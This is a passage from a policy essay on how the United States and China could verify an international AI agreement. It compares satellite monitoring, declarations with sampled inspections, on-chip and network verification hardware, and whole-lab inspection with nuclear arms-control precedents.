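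**Satellite-friendly measures** require more active help. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes them for American and Russian nuclear forces as "cooperative technical means". One side would choose a silo or a docked submarine, and the other would open the hatch as a satellite passed over. Shrouds could hide parts not covered by the agreement. Bombers and mobile launchers could carry unique markings visible from space. Crews could also uncover a missile's warheads to be counted, though the count would only be an upper limit because some might be decoys.

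Commercial satellite images may not be sharp enough for all of this. In one image with 30-centimetre resolution, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the shapes in a submarine's open tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. American spy satellites can resolve about 10 centimetres. But a government can publish commercial images as evidence without revealing what its secret satellites can do.

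A data centre is harder to display than a missile silo because its chips sit in stacked racks, and a satellite could not count them through an open door. Owners could still leave their cooling equipment outdoors, or announce a shutdown in advance so that thermal satellites could confirm it. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends that states take steps like these voluntarily, without waiting for a treaty.

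Morić and Korda also suggest counting rules, which assign every missile of a type the same number of warheads. An AI deal could similarly assume that every data centre contains the most efficient chips available. Monitors would then need to know only each centre's electrical power. China would probably object, because such a rule would more than double the computing power counted for Huawei's operating buildings at Horinger.

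### Declarations with occasional inspections

In this arrangement, each state would list its data centres and chips, and inspectors would visit a sample. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further and would have chips tracked continuously. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, also describes a way to check declarations of training runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before providing access. A false declaration would require both companies to lie, unless the developer owned the data centre.

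The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts that treaty's quota at 18 inspections a year. Suppose a country declared 100 AI data centres and lied about five of them. Visits to 18 randomly chosen sites would have a 64% chance of including at least one of the five. If the country lied about only one, the chance would be 18%. If it hid its extra chips at an undeclared site, routine visits would never find them.

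Monitors would still need intelligence to find such a site. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States and Russia relied on national technical means for most of their information even after they added data exchanges and inspections in the 1980s.

A government could use even a simple list of a rival's chips and their locations to work out which parts are in short supply and which sites to attack first in a war.

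### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, describes a system for checking what chips are computing. It covers only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Three of its six layers rely on equipment:

- **Chips with built-in security features** would record traces of their own work.
- **Network taps** would intercept data passing between chips, so that a trusted device could compare it with what the owner declared.
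- **Power meters and other sensors** would help estimate how much computing a site had done. A secure computer would then repeat samples of the declared work to see whether they matched.

The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be enough to verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. Satellite images are only a supplement.

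The sensors would work somewhat like an audit, by revealing computing that a site's owner could not account for. If the owner of Colossus 2 could account for only 90% of a month's computing there, the missing tenth would be about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than enough to break a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup>. Enforcing such a ceiling at a very large site would require measurements with errors far smaller than 10%.

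Governments could start using the three layers that rely on people fairly soon. But all three might fail together, because the same loyal employees could refuse to blow the whistle, lie in interviews and avoid foreign spies.

The equipment would take longer. Baker and coauthors expect that states could get around it until researchers solve a list of technical problems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which uses network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish the results, including failures. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, experts' estimates for equipment that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

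If the equipment worked, it might ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An article in Lawfare explains that cryptographic methods can let one country prove the result of a calculation to another without revealing the data behind it. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Chinese commentary by Dong on Tsinghua University's website, makes much the same case. This is encouraging because both sides would benefit from such methods. But the proof is only as trustworthy as the device that produces it, and each government would suspect that the other's devices contained back doors. The UN board recommends that several countries audit the equipment together. It also mentions neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard jointly.

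The equipment could also create new dangers. A compromised network tap might leak a model, and a chip that can report a violation might also let someone switch it off remotely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argue that the two governments could verify a slowdown now, without any of this equipment. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of experiments, but could not change anything. Many companies already log this information for their own use, and AI systems could help the inspectors search it.

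Inspections would close gaps that satellites cannot. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, inspectors could look at the jobs using the most computing power and ask what each was for. To enforce limits on further training, they could check which skills the training data was meant to improve and test the model before and after that training.

It would also expose almost everything a company knows. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors would add little to the existing risk, because employees move between companies and foreign states can already steal most secrets. But a thief gets only some of what a company has, and risks being caught. Laboratories are also trying to improve their security, and the more they succeed, the more secrets inspectors could expose.

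Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but those inspectors had much narrower access. Coe and Vaynman describe how the INF negotiators chose a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. An AI deal would follow that precedent more closely if inspectors could get answers to specific questions without reading everything.

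Whole-lab inspection would not find a hidden laboratory either. To find one, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use, all of which could miss a covert cluster. They would treat a refusal to admit inspectors as grounds for pressure or sabotage. This is risky, as Iraq shows, because a government may keep inspectors out of a site that does classified work unrelated to the agreement.

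### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can hurt as well as help. It could let each side learn more from less access, but a rival could also use AI tools that detect a prohibited training run to infer other things from the same records. Regular reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival could also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

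A state that fears this will share less. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, so its rival will ask for more access, and politicians who oppose the deal can use the doubt to demand even more. Suppose monitors need 60% of a site's records to be confident, and its owner is willing to share 70%. Better analysis tools might let the monitors manage with 50%. But if the owner is worried about those tools and will now share only 40%, the tools have made the deal impossible.

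The argument is strongest for records that a state can withhold. It is weaker for satellite images, because no government can stop a rival from analysing what is visible from orbit. Outside observation has that advantage, but a government that learned how much its rival could infer might start hiding more.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

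American and Chinese researchers would also have to trust each other's tests. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 24, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn general goals into specific claims that each could check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways for both countries to develop methods they can trust. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical ones both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and companies. This is more cautious than Choussat and Khoja's view that only political will is missing. The two positions are partly compatible, because human inspectors need no new technology but may still be unacceptable to both governments.

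### A first step or false comfort

Supporters of a thin deal hope it would lead to a stronger one. Morić and Korda want satellite-based checks to keep some transparency between the United States and Russia until inspections become possible again. The superpowers followed that path after 1972, but they took 15 years to add inspectors, and the process later reversed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired three years later without a comparable replacement.

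Critics fear that an agreement with little verification would hide a growing danger. Schneider (2022), in *Trust Without Verification*, argued that after more than two years without inspections, Russia could have added hundreds of warheads to its missiles, or even a thousand or more. But in January 2025 the State Department declared "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above New START's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring could have detected a significant violation. The declaration is better evidence that such monitoring works for missiles and launchers, which satellites can count, than for the warheads inside them. Schneider also considered New START's full inspection system seriously defective, so restoring inspections would not have satisfied him.

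An AI agreement would give false comfort if governments assumed that compliance with the limits they could check meant the activities that worried them weren't happening. Suppose satellites confirmed that China was keeping to a cap on data centres, and the United States responded by spending less on intelligence. China could train a prohibited model at permitted sites, and the United States would be less likely to notice than if it had never signed. The cap could still be useful if both governments said openly that it did not limit training and kept looking for hidden projects.

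Coe and Vaynman reasonably object to demands for complete transparency. They note that the nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of civilian plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have learned what to bomb. There might have been no deal if it had required full access. Like SALT II and New START, an AI deal should therefore often be compared with having no deal.

The nuclear agreement Morić and Korda propose would have no fixed duration and would be easy for states to leave. Those terms suit weapons that change slowly, but a limited AI deal would get weaker every year as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to violate it. Setting deadlines, such as chip declarations within six months and inspections within a year, would make the deal more likely to lead to a stronger one.
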